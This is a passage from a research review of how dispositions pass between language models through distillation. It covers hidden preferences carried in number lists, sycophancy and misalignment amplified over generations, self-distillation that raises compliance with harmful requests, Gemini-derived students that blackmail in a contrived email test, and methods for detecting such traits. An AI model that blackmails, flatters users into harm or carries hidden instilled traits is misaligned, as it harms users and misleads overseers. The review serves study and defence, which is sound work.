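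To test how much this mattered, they limited the training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals. With these restrictions, transfer fell sharply between a teacher and student with the same base model, and almost vanished from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of what looks like a hidden signal in on-policy distillation may therefore be the teacher giving higher probabilities to words related to the trait, which would be visible if anyone read the probabilities.

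### A preference without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found surprising evidence about the source of the signal without using a biased teacher. They had a computer fill about 20,000 lists with random numbers from 0 to 999. For each number, they estimated whether training on it would make Llama-3.2-1B more or less likely to name the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained the model on the lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss.

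Before training, the model chose the elephant 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it without the 27 per cent of numbers that counted most against elephants, it chose the elephant 80 per cent of the time. When they left out the numbers most in favour of elephants, it almost never did. Leaving out numbers at random made hardly any difference. The effect was spread across many numbers. When the researchers divided the numbers into ten groups by estimated influence and left out one group at a time, the preference changed steadily from one end of the ranking to the other.

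The student must therefore already link certain numbers with elephants, because no teacher that loved elephants wrote the lists. Here the researchers' selection affected which numbers reached the student, as the teacher's bias did in the earlier experiments. A filter on reasoning traces also selects, so in principle it could shift a disposition that no teacher has. A correctness filter would probably have a weaker effect, because Long and Paulo chose their numbers specifically to change the model's answer.

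The method worked best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token. The most effective numbers varied between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different starting weights or data order. Long and Paulo don't yet know why the method works.

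## Does an instilled disposition fade, hold or grow over generations?

Experiments on subliminal learning usually stop after one student model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it worthwhile to test whether traits persist over several rounds of distillation. Two other studies from 2026 gave a model a new disposition and tracked that disposition through successive generations. In one, the training text openly showed the disposition, and in the other it was hidden in lists of numbers.

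Iterated-learning theory predicts that an instilled disposition will fade if each generation is trained afresh from the base model, because every learner then starts with the base model's prior, which gives the new disposition little weight. The fading should be slower if the bottleneck is wide, meaning that each generation passes more data to the next.

### Seven traits in plain sight

Roe and colleagues studied seven traits: a mystical tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), contempt for humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. They fine-tuned a model on a small seed set of examples of one trait. The model then answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and they trained the next model on its answers.

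The automated rater scored each model's answers to 12 questions. A run counted as amplification if a model's score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

With restarted supervised training, the traits mostly held or faded. When each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and the trait lasted for 20 rounds in some runs. Results were erratic when each generation trained on only a few dozen answers. The lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each generation trained on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it was almost gone by the sixth round.

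Two extra examples of a trait shouldn't make it disappear, so chance probably played a large part. To check, Roe and colleagues repeated runs in which the trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained that model.

The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples were the fewest that pushed the first model's score above 5, while 16 pushed it above 40 and 18 above 80. Because these thresholds are so close together, many of the retrained models never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify. The results also varied by trait. In repeats that kept the same first model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 and the lucky trait in none of 20.

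As a disposition grew stronger, the models' answers usually became less coherent. The luckiest models wrote almost nothing but emojis, and the most hopeless repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since people would notice a broken model. But some of the sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication, so the safeguard may be weakest for a trait that users enjoy.

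In a second set of runs, the models continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition, into whole documents. This setup was meant to resemble how models learn from web pages. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In two clear cases, bliss and misalignment in Qwen3-32B, the trait grew when each generation trained on 30 documents but held or faded with 50. Amplification was somewhat less fragile here, as a few of the 12 cases recurred under different training settings.

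### Preference training makes traits grow

Traits grew reliably only when Roe and colleagues used DPO. In each round, the better response in every pair came from the previous generation and the worse one from the original model, as if users always preferred the newest version. When each generation also started from the previous one's weights, bliss and the lucky trait grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately and misalignment barely grew. The traits also grew when the worse responses came from the model two generations back.

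The rater's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of these runs, although the sentences became very short. In the lucky runs, the models' word choice became less predictable as the trait grew, so they weren't just settling on one stock phrase. Continued DPO can therefore change a model's disposition a great deal while the model still seems to work.

Restarting from the original model mostly stopped the growth. In these runs, the scores for the lucky trait and for contempt for humanity never rose much above the original model's, with one exception. That run combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs, and its score rose until the second round and then stopped rising. These results show that restarting prevents a weak trait from building up, but they don't show what it does to a strong one.

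### Why restarting matters for one method and not another

Inherited weights don't cause growth by themselves. When Roe and colleagues used continued supervised training, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats, about as often as with restarts. Continued training on documents produced no growth. Their explanation is that copying loses something each time, whereas continued DPO keeps pushing the model towards its predecessor and away from the original.

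As a simplified illustration, let D be how far a model has moved from the original towards the trait. Suppose one round of supervised training closes a fraction s of the gap between a model and the text it learns from, and one round of DPO moves the model by s times the gap between the better and worse responses.

| Training | Starting point | Next generation | After five rounds, if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
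| Supervised, restarted | 0 | sD | 0.03D |
| Supervised, continued | D | D | D |
| DPO, restarted | 0 | sD | 0.03D |
| DPO, continued | D | (1 + s)D | 7.6D |

In continued supervised training, the model learns from its own text, so on average the training data matches what it already writes. In continued DPO, the difference between the newest model and the original grows every round, and so does the size of the next step. In supervised training, s approaches 1 as the amount of data increases, which is consistent with the traits that held when each generation trained on 250 or more answers.

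The calculation rules out growth under supervised training, so the rare cases of it must have another cause, such as chance in small samples. In DPO, s can be greater than 1, because the loss still rewards a model for going beyond the better responses. That could explain why a trait grew in the one restarted run with unusually heavy training, but not why the growth then stopped.

In iterated learning terms, continued training makes one generation's result the next generation's prior, and preference data adds selection. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes selection mathematically. In its setup, a developer and the public take turns choosing among a language model's outputs, and the next model learns from their choices. If the two agree on which outputs are best, those outputs eventually displace the others.

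Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic and that selection doubles their odds in every round. After seven rounds the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, so 56 per cent of the answers are sycophantic. But selection can only favour what the model already produces. Falahati and colleagues also assume that each new model reproduces the chosen outputs perfectly, so nothing pulls it back towards a prior. They tested the theory on GPT-2 by selecting for a surface feature, sentences of exactly four words, and the model reached that length within ten rounds. The test does not show that selection also works on a value.

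A disposition can also grow when nobody has instilled it or selected for it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model act as its own teacher. The teacher's prompt contained an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without the cue in its own prompt. They trained on 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely.

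After repeated rounds, Qwen3 14B's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31 to 97 per cent, and Phi-4 14B's from 26 to 94 per cent. Their scores in mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed. The compliance figures are peaks, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the checkpoint that scored highest for misalignment on a sample of the test questions.

Compliance didn't rise when the teacher stayed fixed at the original model, or when the researchers fine-tuned the model on its first safe answers. The teacher therefore has to change along with the student. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, and that each round adds to the shift. As in continued DPO, the model never reaches its target. Whether compliance rises depends on the cue, since "Do not help with my request" lowered it or left it about the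 same.

### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a hidden trait over ten generations of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that named the owl, then had this teacher continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the answers containing nothing but digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on these answers with LoRA, and that copy wrote the number lists used to train the next generation, which again started from the original model. They ran three such lineages.

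The preference for owls was measured in two ways. Each model answered 20 questions three times each, all inviting it to choose an animal, and the answers that mentioned an owl were counted. A probe also measured how far each model's internal activations had shifted in the direction associated with the preference.

To build the probe, they recorded the activations of each teacher and of the original model at the end of 20 other questions about animals, and took the average difference between the two as a direction. They scored each lineage along the direction from the other two lineages' teachers, so that a student couldn't score well just by copying quirks of its own teacher.

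In an invented example with two activations instead of thousands, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the student's activations differ from the original model's by (70, 60). The student then scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 90. If its teacher scores 160, the student has kept 0.56 of the teacher's shift.

| Model | Answers that mention an owl (%) | Probe score as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
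| Teacher | 100 | 1.00 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6 | 0.75 |
| Generation 10 | 21.1 | 0.58 |

Both measures fell most in the first generation. That was also the only step where the type of training data changed, since the teacher had learned from text about owls and every student learned from numbers. Much of the total loss may therefore come from that switch rather than from repeated copying.

The two measures also gave different results when the system prompt changed. The tests above used Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, the three students in generation 10 didn't mention an owl in any of their 180 answers, while the teachers still did in 75 to 87 per cent of theirs. The probe score stayed positive on every question, although it fell to about 30 per cent of its default-prompt value.

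This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that a student can attach a preference to the prompt it was trained with.

### Is the trait still there when the behaviour stops?

A positive probe score doesn't prove that a model still has an owl preference. In a fourth lineage, only 444 of the teacher's 30,000 number lists passed the filter, and the students' answers didn't show the preference. Those students' probe scores were still 15 to 18 per cent of their teacher's with the default prompt, but about zero with the empty one. The owl students also scored positively along a decoy direction made from two sets of questions about dolphins.

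A steering test gives better evidence. Vo and colleagues steered the original model with the difference in activations between it and each generation-10 student. The original model then mentioned an owl in 21.1 per cent of its answers with the default prompt and 18.9 per cent with the empty one. The same procedure had no effect with students from the fourth lineage or from a control lineage whose first model had no owl preference.

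The change in the student therefore still contained something that could produce mentions of owls, even with a prompt under which the student never mentioned them. But the added vector was almost as large as the model's own activations at that layer. The result shows that a strong push in this direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the student relies on the same direction when it answers normally.

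### How slowly does it fade?

After the first generation, the probe score closely followed a power law:

score at generation k = c × k^(−0.11)

Here c is a constant. Doubling the number of generations multiplies the score by 2^(−0.11) = 0.93, a loss of about 7 per cent. Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to the first seven generations and used it to predict the scores for the next three. The predictions were 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575, and the measured scores were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575.

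If the curve continued to hold, the score would still be 0.45 at generation 100. But over the last five generations the score fell by about 1.5 per cent per generation, and at that rate it would reach 0.15 by generation 100. Ten generations are too few to tell these possibilities apart. The owl answers are noisier still, and Vo and colleagues can't say whether they would fall to zero or level off.

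The three lineages are also not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because an unusually large share of their teachers' lists had passed the filter. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed. All eight always named the owl, but the share of each teacher's lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent.

The size of the training set has a large effect. In a separate test, a student trained on all the surviving lists from a good teacher mentioned owls in 36.7 per cent of its answers. Students trained on 444 of those lists did so in 3.9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the original model. Some lineages would therefore lose nearly all of the visible preference in the first generation.

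### Where the theory fits loosely

The theory correctly predicts the direction of change in Vo and colleagues' lineages. It can also explain why the loss was gradual. Each student trained on roughly 20,000 to 29,000 lists, which is a wide bottleneck, though each list contains very little evidence about owls.

The shape of the curve is harder to explain. In a chain with two hypotheses, the distance from the prior shrinks by the same factor in every generation, but here the loss slowed down. The loss can also slow down in a chain with many hypotheses if some differences fade quickly and others slowly, because after a few generations only the slow-fading ones are left. For example, the parts of the teacher's change that most affected its numbers might survive copying better than the rest. The theory is consistent with this pattern, but it doesn't predict an exponent of 0.11.

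Roe and colleagues' supervised runs test the theory only weakly, because a trait that holds for 20 generations could be stable or could be returning to the prior too slowly to notice. Their hopelessness runs fit the theory less well. The original Qwen3-4B scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness, yet some lineages rose to between 83 and 99. Chance could carry a few chains away from the prior, but the growth recurred in two thirds of the repeats from the same first models, so it needs another explanation. Those models were collapsing into repetition, which the theory doesn't cover because it treats learners as choosing among fixed hypotheses.

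Some growth may come from the software that generates the data. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained restarted chains on ordinary text and found that a common setting can give every request the same sequence of random numbers. When they also reused that sequence in every generation, it favoured the same words each time, and training made those words even more likely.

In one chain that reused the same random numbers in every generation, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98 to 15 per cent in three generations, and a single phrase spread to nearly every text. When the random numbers changed with each generation, the share stayed at about 95 per cent. Reusing random numbers can therefore make an arbitrary phrase spread even though neither the model's prior nor any human preference favours it. Researchers who want to attribute growth to a model's disposition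 need to give every request its own random numbers.

### Lineages that used reasoning traces

Neither Roe and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues passed traits on through reasoning traces. No published study seems to have instilled a disposition in a model and then followed it through several generations of traces. The closest experiments repeatedly train a model on its own traces to improve a skill, and few measure anything else.

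The chemistry model that learned from Kimi K3 is one of the few. It still rarely backtracked throughout two rounds of further training on its own traces, but Aneesh and colleagues found that it became more easily swayed. At each stage, they repeated the test of telling it that its answers were wrong, and compared the result with its response to a neutral request to review them.

| Stage of training | Accuracy lost when told it was wrong (percentage points) | Loss as a share of accuracy (%) |
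|---|---|---|
| After learning from Kimi K3's traces | 3.7 | 13 |
| After supervised training on its own traces | 4.1 | 11 |
| After DPO on its own traces | 9.2 | 22 |

The last column shows that having more correct answers to lose doesn't fully explain the model's jump after DPO. As in Roe and colleagues' experiments, supervised training changed little and continued DPO changed a lot. The resemblance is only suggestive because this was one lineage with a single round of each method. The DPO pairs were also chosen for the correctness of the predicted molecule, which didn't directly reward giving way under pressure.

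*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) addresses a different habit that could build up in such a lineage, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. This reasoning passes a filter that checks only the final answer, so the model learns to repeat it, and the damage accumulates over several rounds. Part of the proposed remedy is to recalculate every arithmetic step that a program can read and keep only the traces in which all of those steps are correct.

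In the baker trace, this stricter filter would confirm the calculations but still pass on the cheerful tone and the remark about the shelters.

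## What do developers' own training pipelines show?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put a disposition into a model themselves. Developers usually start with a finished model that does something odd, and have to work out which part of its training is responsible. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal account of such a search, which looked for the causes of three unwelcome traits in the company's Gemini models.

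The Google DeepMind team looked at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because of the results in its previous post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The researchers applied Gemini's SFT, but no reinforcement learning, to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the released versions. Both scored much the same on alignment dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, a coding task that tempts models to cheat, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add little to these properties in Gemini. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

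### Three traits and how to score them

The first trait is negative emotion. A tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and an automated rater scores the intensity of negative emotion in the model's replies from 0 to 10.

Another trait is date confusion, meaning doubt that the year is 2026. The model gets 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026, and the score is the percentage of responses that express this doubt in either the reasoning or the answer.

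The last behavior is blackmail, measured with a modified version of a test from Anthropic. The model handles a company's email and comes across evidence of an affair, which it could use as leverage. The score is the percentage of responses that a rater judges to be blackmail. The researchers call the scenario highly contrived.

### Changing only the teacher

The researchers trained the same student, the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and changed only the source of the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set, Kimi K2.5 another, and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a third. The fourth set was the original Olmo data, with traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

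Because every student saw the same prompts, differences between them must come from the responses. But the teachers differed in many ways at once, unlike Tang and Yen's, which differed mainly in their attitude to harm. A student of Gemini might blackmail more because of some feature of Gemini's writing other than its attitude to harm. The team also didn't test the reasoning and the final answers separately, so the results apply to whole responses.

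Date confusion and blackmail both depended on the teacher. Both behaviors persisted when Flash learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it learned from the Olmo data or from Kimi's or GLM's responses. Students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher, but students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more.

A low blackmail score can mean that a model didn't notice the opportunity, so the researchers also had a rater check whether the model recognised it in its reasoning. Olmo almost never did. Flash trained on the Olmo data recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, but was the least likely to act on it when it did. So training on Olmo's data seems to have made Flash less inclined to blackmail, not just less likely to notice that it could.

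Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Some of Gemini's prompts may draw out frustrated responses, or the prompts may leave open how the model should react to criticism. Pretraining also matters, since Flash scored well above Olmo's base model after both had trained on Olmo data. In iterated-learning terms, a student relies on its prior where the training data don't determine how it should respond.

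### Swapping responses and deleting them

The researchers then mixed Gemini's responses with those in the Olmo data. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's responses, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail appeared with less Gemini data than date confusion did.

Next, they picked groups of prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's response had a particular feature, such as mentioning a date (734 prompts) or playing a role (540). For each group, they tried swapping one model's responses for the other's, and also tried deleting the prompts.

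Date confusion disappeared when Olmo's responses replaced Gemini's on just the 734 date prompts. It appeared when Gemini's responses were used on those prompts and Olmo's on all the others. Swapping the responses to the 540 role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. However, deleting either group of prompts had almost no effect.

The 734 responses to date prompts can decide whether a trait appears, yet leaving them out can make no difference. A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose each of these responses moves the student 0.2 units towards date confusion if Gemini wrote it, and 0.2 units away if it comes from the Olmo data. Responses to the other 9,266 prompts work the same way, but each moves the student only 0.01 units.

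| Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Responses to the 734 date prompts | Total push | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 93 + 147 = 240 | Date confusion |
| Gemini | Deleted | 93 | Date confusion |
| Gemini | Olmo | 93 − 147 = −54 | Little or none |
| Olmo | Gemini | −93 + 147 = 54 | Date confusion |
| Olmo | Deleted | −93 | Little or none |

A simplified explanation is that deleting the date prompts removes the strongest evidence for the trait but leaves weak evidence for it elsewhere, while swapping the responses adds strong evidence against it. This is too simple because the actual score rose gradually as Gemini's share grew, rather than jumping at a threshold. The researchers also note that replacing a response changes the training more than removing it does, so a successful swap is little evidence of how well a filter would work.

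They attribute blackmail to the student picking up Gemini's readiness to play a role, which leads it to play the blackmailer too. But role play is unlikely to be the whole cause, because almost every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail, including some without role play. In one run, they used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts from a safety collection, all of which at least one of the two models had refused. Blackmail rose even though these prompts made up less than 1 per cent of the data.

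### Seven explanations for why filtering fails

The calculation assumes that responses without dates still make a student more prone to date confusion. The team listed seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering, and the experiments give evidence against several of them for date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible explanation | Evidence from date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Still possible |
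| Subliminal learning | Weakened, because teacher and student started from different weights |
| The student learned in pretraining what Gemini is like, and fine-tuning tells it that it is Gemini | Simple versions weakened, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student works out from the responses what kind of assistant would write them, and that assistant has the trait | Still possible |
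| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the student falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because the same prompts gave different results with different teachers |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data would change it | Weakened, because the trait disappeared with Olmo data |

The two explanations that mention an assistant's character are versions of the persona selection model, in which a pretrained model can imitate many characters and fine-tuning selects one that fits the examples. A student trained on thousands of Gemini's responses might adopt a Gemini-like character and its other habits, including some that never appear in the examples.

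The case against subliminal learning isn't conclusive, because hidden signals sometimes pass between models with different starting weights, and two Gemini models might be similar enough for this. But the strong effect of the date prompts suggests that the responses' content about dates mattered more than a signal spread evenly through Gemini's output.

Some of this evidence is preliminary. The post is a research update, automated raters produced every score, and the researchers chose the groups of prompts mostly by guessing what might matter.

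### Filtering Olmo's data

In a related project, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on more ordinary habits. They trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of its fine-tuning examples, using LoRA to save money. The seven behaviours they studied included using bold type, giving both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid.

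They used several methods to rank the examples by how strongly each seemed to encourage a behaviour, then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained the model. This generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random, except for refusals of harmful requests. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", but the model still told users that their feelings were valid after they removed a tenth of its training data.

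Rosser and Lee also checked that their methods could find bad data when the source was clear. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9 per cent. When an automated rater chose which 6,000 to remove, it caught 97 per cent of the financial examples, and the misaligned answers disappeared.

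The difference may be that Olmo had already been trained on examples of the ordinary habits before fine-tuning. The last stage of its pretraining includes reasoning traces and examples of following instructions, so fine-tuning could bring out assistant behaviour it had already learned to imitate. In line with this, training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, though not refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of Olmo that hadn't been through that stage.

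Removing bold type from the training examples didn't help either, and the model used it just as often. One reader who tried a quick replication found that removing it from the right examples did help, so this result is less certain than the others.

A habit that appears after distillation may therefore not come from the traces used in that round. The student could have learned it during pretraining, in which case filtering the new traces wouldn't remove it.

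### A replication with open models

Arthur Conmy, a research engineer on the same Google DeepMind team, repeated some of the Gemini experiments with open models at a time when he was unaffiliated with the company. He had teacher models answer 20,000 Olmo prompts, then used LoRA to train students from other model families on the responses. Only the blackmail experiment used reasoning traces; in the others, the teachers answered without reasoning first.

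Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that readily expresses distress, to its student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, even after a filter removed examples with any trace of negative emotion. The student's average score was 0.68 out of 10 after one pass of the filter, which removed 1,011 examples, and 0.63 after several combined passes, which removed 1,988. The ranges across repeated runs overlapped. A student of Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than Gemma's student in both cases.

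This differs from the Gemini result, where the choice of teacher hardly affected negative emotion. Gemma 3's distress may be strong enough to show up in its responses to Olmo prompts. The effect on the student was also mild, and most scores were low.

The replication also tested whether the student was distressed because it believed it was Gemma. After training on data without any mention of Google or its models, it stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as distressed. This counts against the idea that the student was acting out what it had learned about Gemma in pretraining.

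In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. In a third experiment, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The test questions covered subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as Tiananmen, and the score was the number of documented facts the model denied.

| Training data | Blackmail by Nemotron (%) | Facts denied by Llama (%) |
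|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | about 1 |
| Teacher's responses | 25.8 | over 30 |
| Teacher's responses, with related examples deleted | 26.2 | about 35 |
| Teacher's responses, with another model answering related prompts | 8.7 | about 5 |

In both experiments, deleting examples failed and training on another model's answers helped. In the blackmail experiment, the related examples were 844 role-play prompts, and the replacement answers came from Qwen3.5-9B. In the censorship experiment, only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, so a filter had almost nothing to remove. The last row shows the result of adding 660 questions about China with answers from Gemma 3. When the answers came from Qwen instead, the student denied 48 per cent of the facts.

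Llama must have learned Qwen's denials from responses on other subjects, possibly from answers about politics in general, which a filter for Chinese subjects would not remove.

The tendency to blackmail did not transfer to every model. Qwen3.5-9B-Base learned from the same Gemma 4 traces as Nemotron but blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of cases. Llama-3.2-3B also showed almost no blackmail, but it often wrote gibberish in the test, so its score is weak evidence about its disposition.

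The transfer of date confusion remains untested in open models, because none of the teachers clearly had it. Eight older Gemma and Gemini models showed no doubt about the year in 704 responses. But newer Gemini Flash models didn't either, which suggests the test was too weak. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post found some date confusion in two Gemma models, though not much more than in Qwen.

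### Distillation between companies

Google DeepMind could choose its teacher models and record what each wrote. When one company trains on another's outputs, outsiders may not know which model was the teacher, or whether there was one.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi), Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies allege that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Just Security reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about seven times the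 number of examples used to teach Olmo 3 to reason.

Some of the alleged collection targeted reasoning. American companies often hide their models' traces, and the agencies describe prompts to narrate the reasoning behind an answer the model has already given. Such a narration may contain fewer false starts than the original trace, as Kimi K3's chemistry traces did when it had the answer in advance. A student trained on these narrations could learn a different reasoning style from the one the teacher uses to solve problems.

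China rejects the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard, Chen and Li report in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

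People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models' progress. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) cites a US official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Two months earlier, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had said similar claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence.

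AsiaOne reports that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them, producing 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Translation would probably destroy any signal hidden in o1's choice of words, but it would keep the opinions and much of the structure. It could also add some of GPT-4o mini's habits.

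No published study seems to have measured which dispositions the six companies' models inherited from American ones. Google DeepMind scored Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 on its three traits, but those scores don't show where the traits came from. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, a personal blog post by ignacyr (2026), reports that Kimi K3 calls itself Claude 15 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence even of distillation, because a model can also learn the name from conversations posted online.

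The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for American AI developers, warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. This is plausible, since a student model doesn't receive the filters and monitoring around its teacher. But Tang and Yen's student models also picked up caution from cautious teachers, so distillation could make a model's own behaviour either more or less cautious.

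Dispositions could also pass in the other direction, from a Chinese teacher to an American student. Penligent, a security company, describes a July 2026 study by the company CTGT in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned financial reasoning with help from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers found no statistically significant transfer of DeepSeek's selective responses to sensitive prompts. In the open-model replication, Llama did pick up Qwen's denials. Llama learned from answers on many subjects, while CTGT's student learned about finance, but the two studies also used different models and tests, so the subject matter may not explain the difference.

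A company that has kept its training data could measure the teacher's influence directly by replacing the American model's responses with another teacher's, retraining the student on the same prompts and seeing which dispositions change. Outsiders can only compare the finished models, and any resemblance between Claude and Kimi could come from pretraining on much of the same text.

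## Can unwanted dispositions be detected or stopped on the way?

A developer can look for an unwanted disposition in the training data, limit it while the student trains, or search for it in the finished student. The simplest defence is to delete examples that seem related to the disposition, but this barely reduced date confusion and blackmail in Gemini's student. Researchers have tried several methods that don't require recognising bad examples, but they mostly tested them on preferences for particular animals passed on through lists of numbers.

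### Scoring data for a known trait

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) screen training data with directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. They find each direction the same way as a steering vector, then run each training response through the model and measure how far the activations point in that direction. Some prompts draw out a trait from any model, so they subtract the score of the model's own response to the same prompt. If a training response scores 3.0 for sycophancy and the model's own response scores 1.2, the difference is 1.8. A dataset with a high average difference should make a student more sycophantic. They tested this on ordinary questions and answers with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

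Another possible score is the preference gap, which compares a response's probability under biased and neutral prompts. Liu, Dong and colleagues sorted number lists from a malicious Qwen2.5-7B teacher into six groups by gap and trained a student on each group. The students trained on the three highest-gap groups gave malicious answers 33 to 41 per cent of the time. The rate was 13 and 16 per cent for the next two groups and zero for the lowest. Removing only the highest-scoring sixth of the lists would therefore probably leave most of the effect.

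The gap can also mislead when a developer compares different carriers. Python expressions from an owl-loving teacher had an average gap of 0.144 per token, while mathematics solutions had a gap of 0.002. But the student's preference for owls fell slightly after training on the Python expressions and rose from 1.1 to 18.7 per cent after training on the mathematics solutions.

### Putting a hidden trait into words

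Both scores require the developer to name a trait in advance. SALVE, a method from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for the trait instead. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, then no other prompt should fit the teacher's data better. For a candidate prompt s, the expected training loss is

L(s) = H + KL(teacher's responses ‖ model's responses under s)

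Here H measures the randomness of the teacher's responses and is the same for every s. The KL divergence is zero only when the model under prompt s gives each response the same probability as the teacher did. SALVE therefore looks for the system prompt with the lowest loss, keeping the model's weights fixed.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE begins by putting 128 adjustable vectors where the words of the system prompt would go, and trains them until the model predicts the data as well as it can. These vectors don't correspond to words, so SALVE then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model often gives a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant". To avoid this, SALVE builds the prompt sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of the four best drafts, and SALVE keeps the four new drafts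 that best predict a sample of 256 training examples.

The researchers tried this on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and one described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven older prompt-search methods were run 20 times each and never produced a prompt that named the animal.

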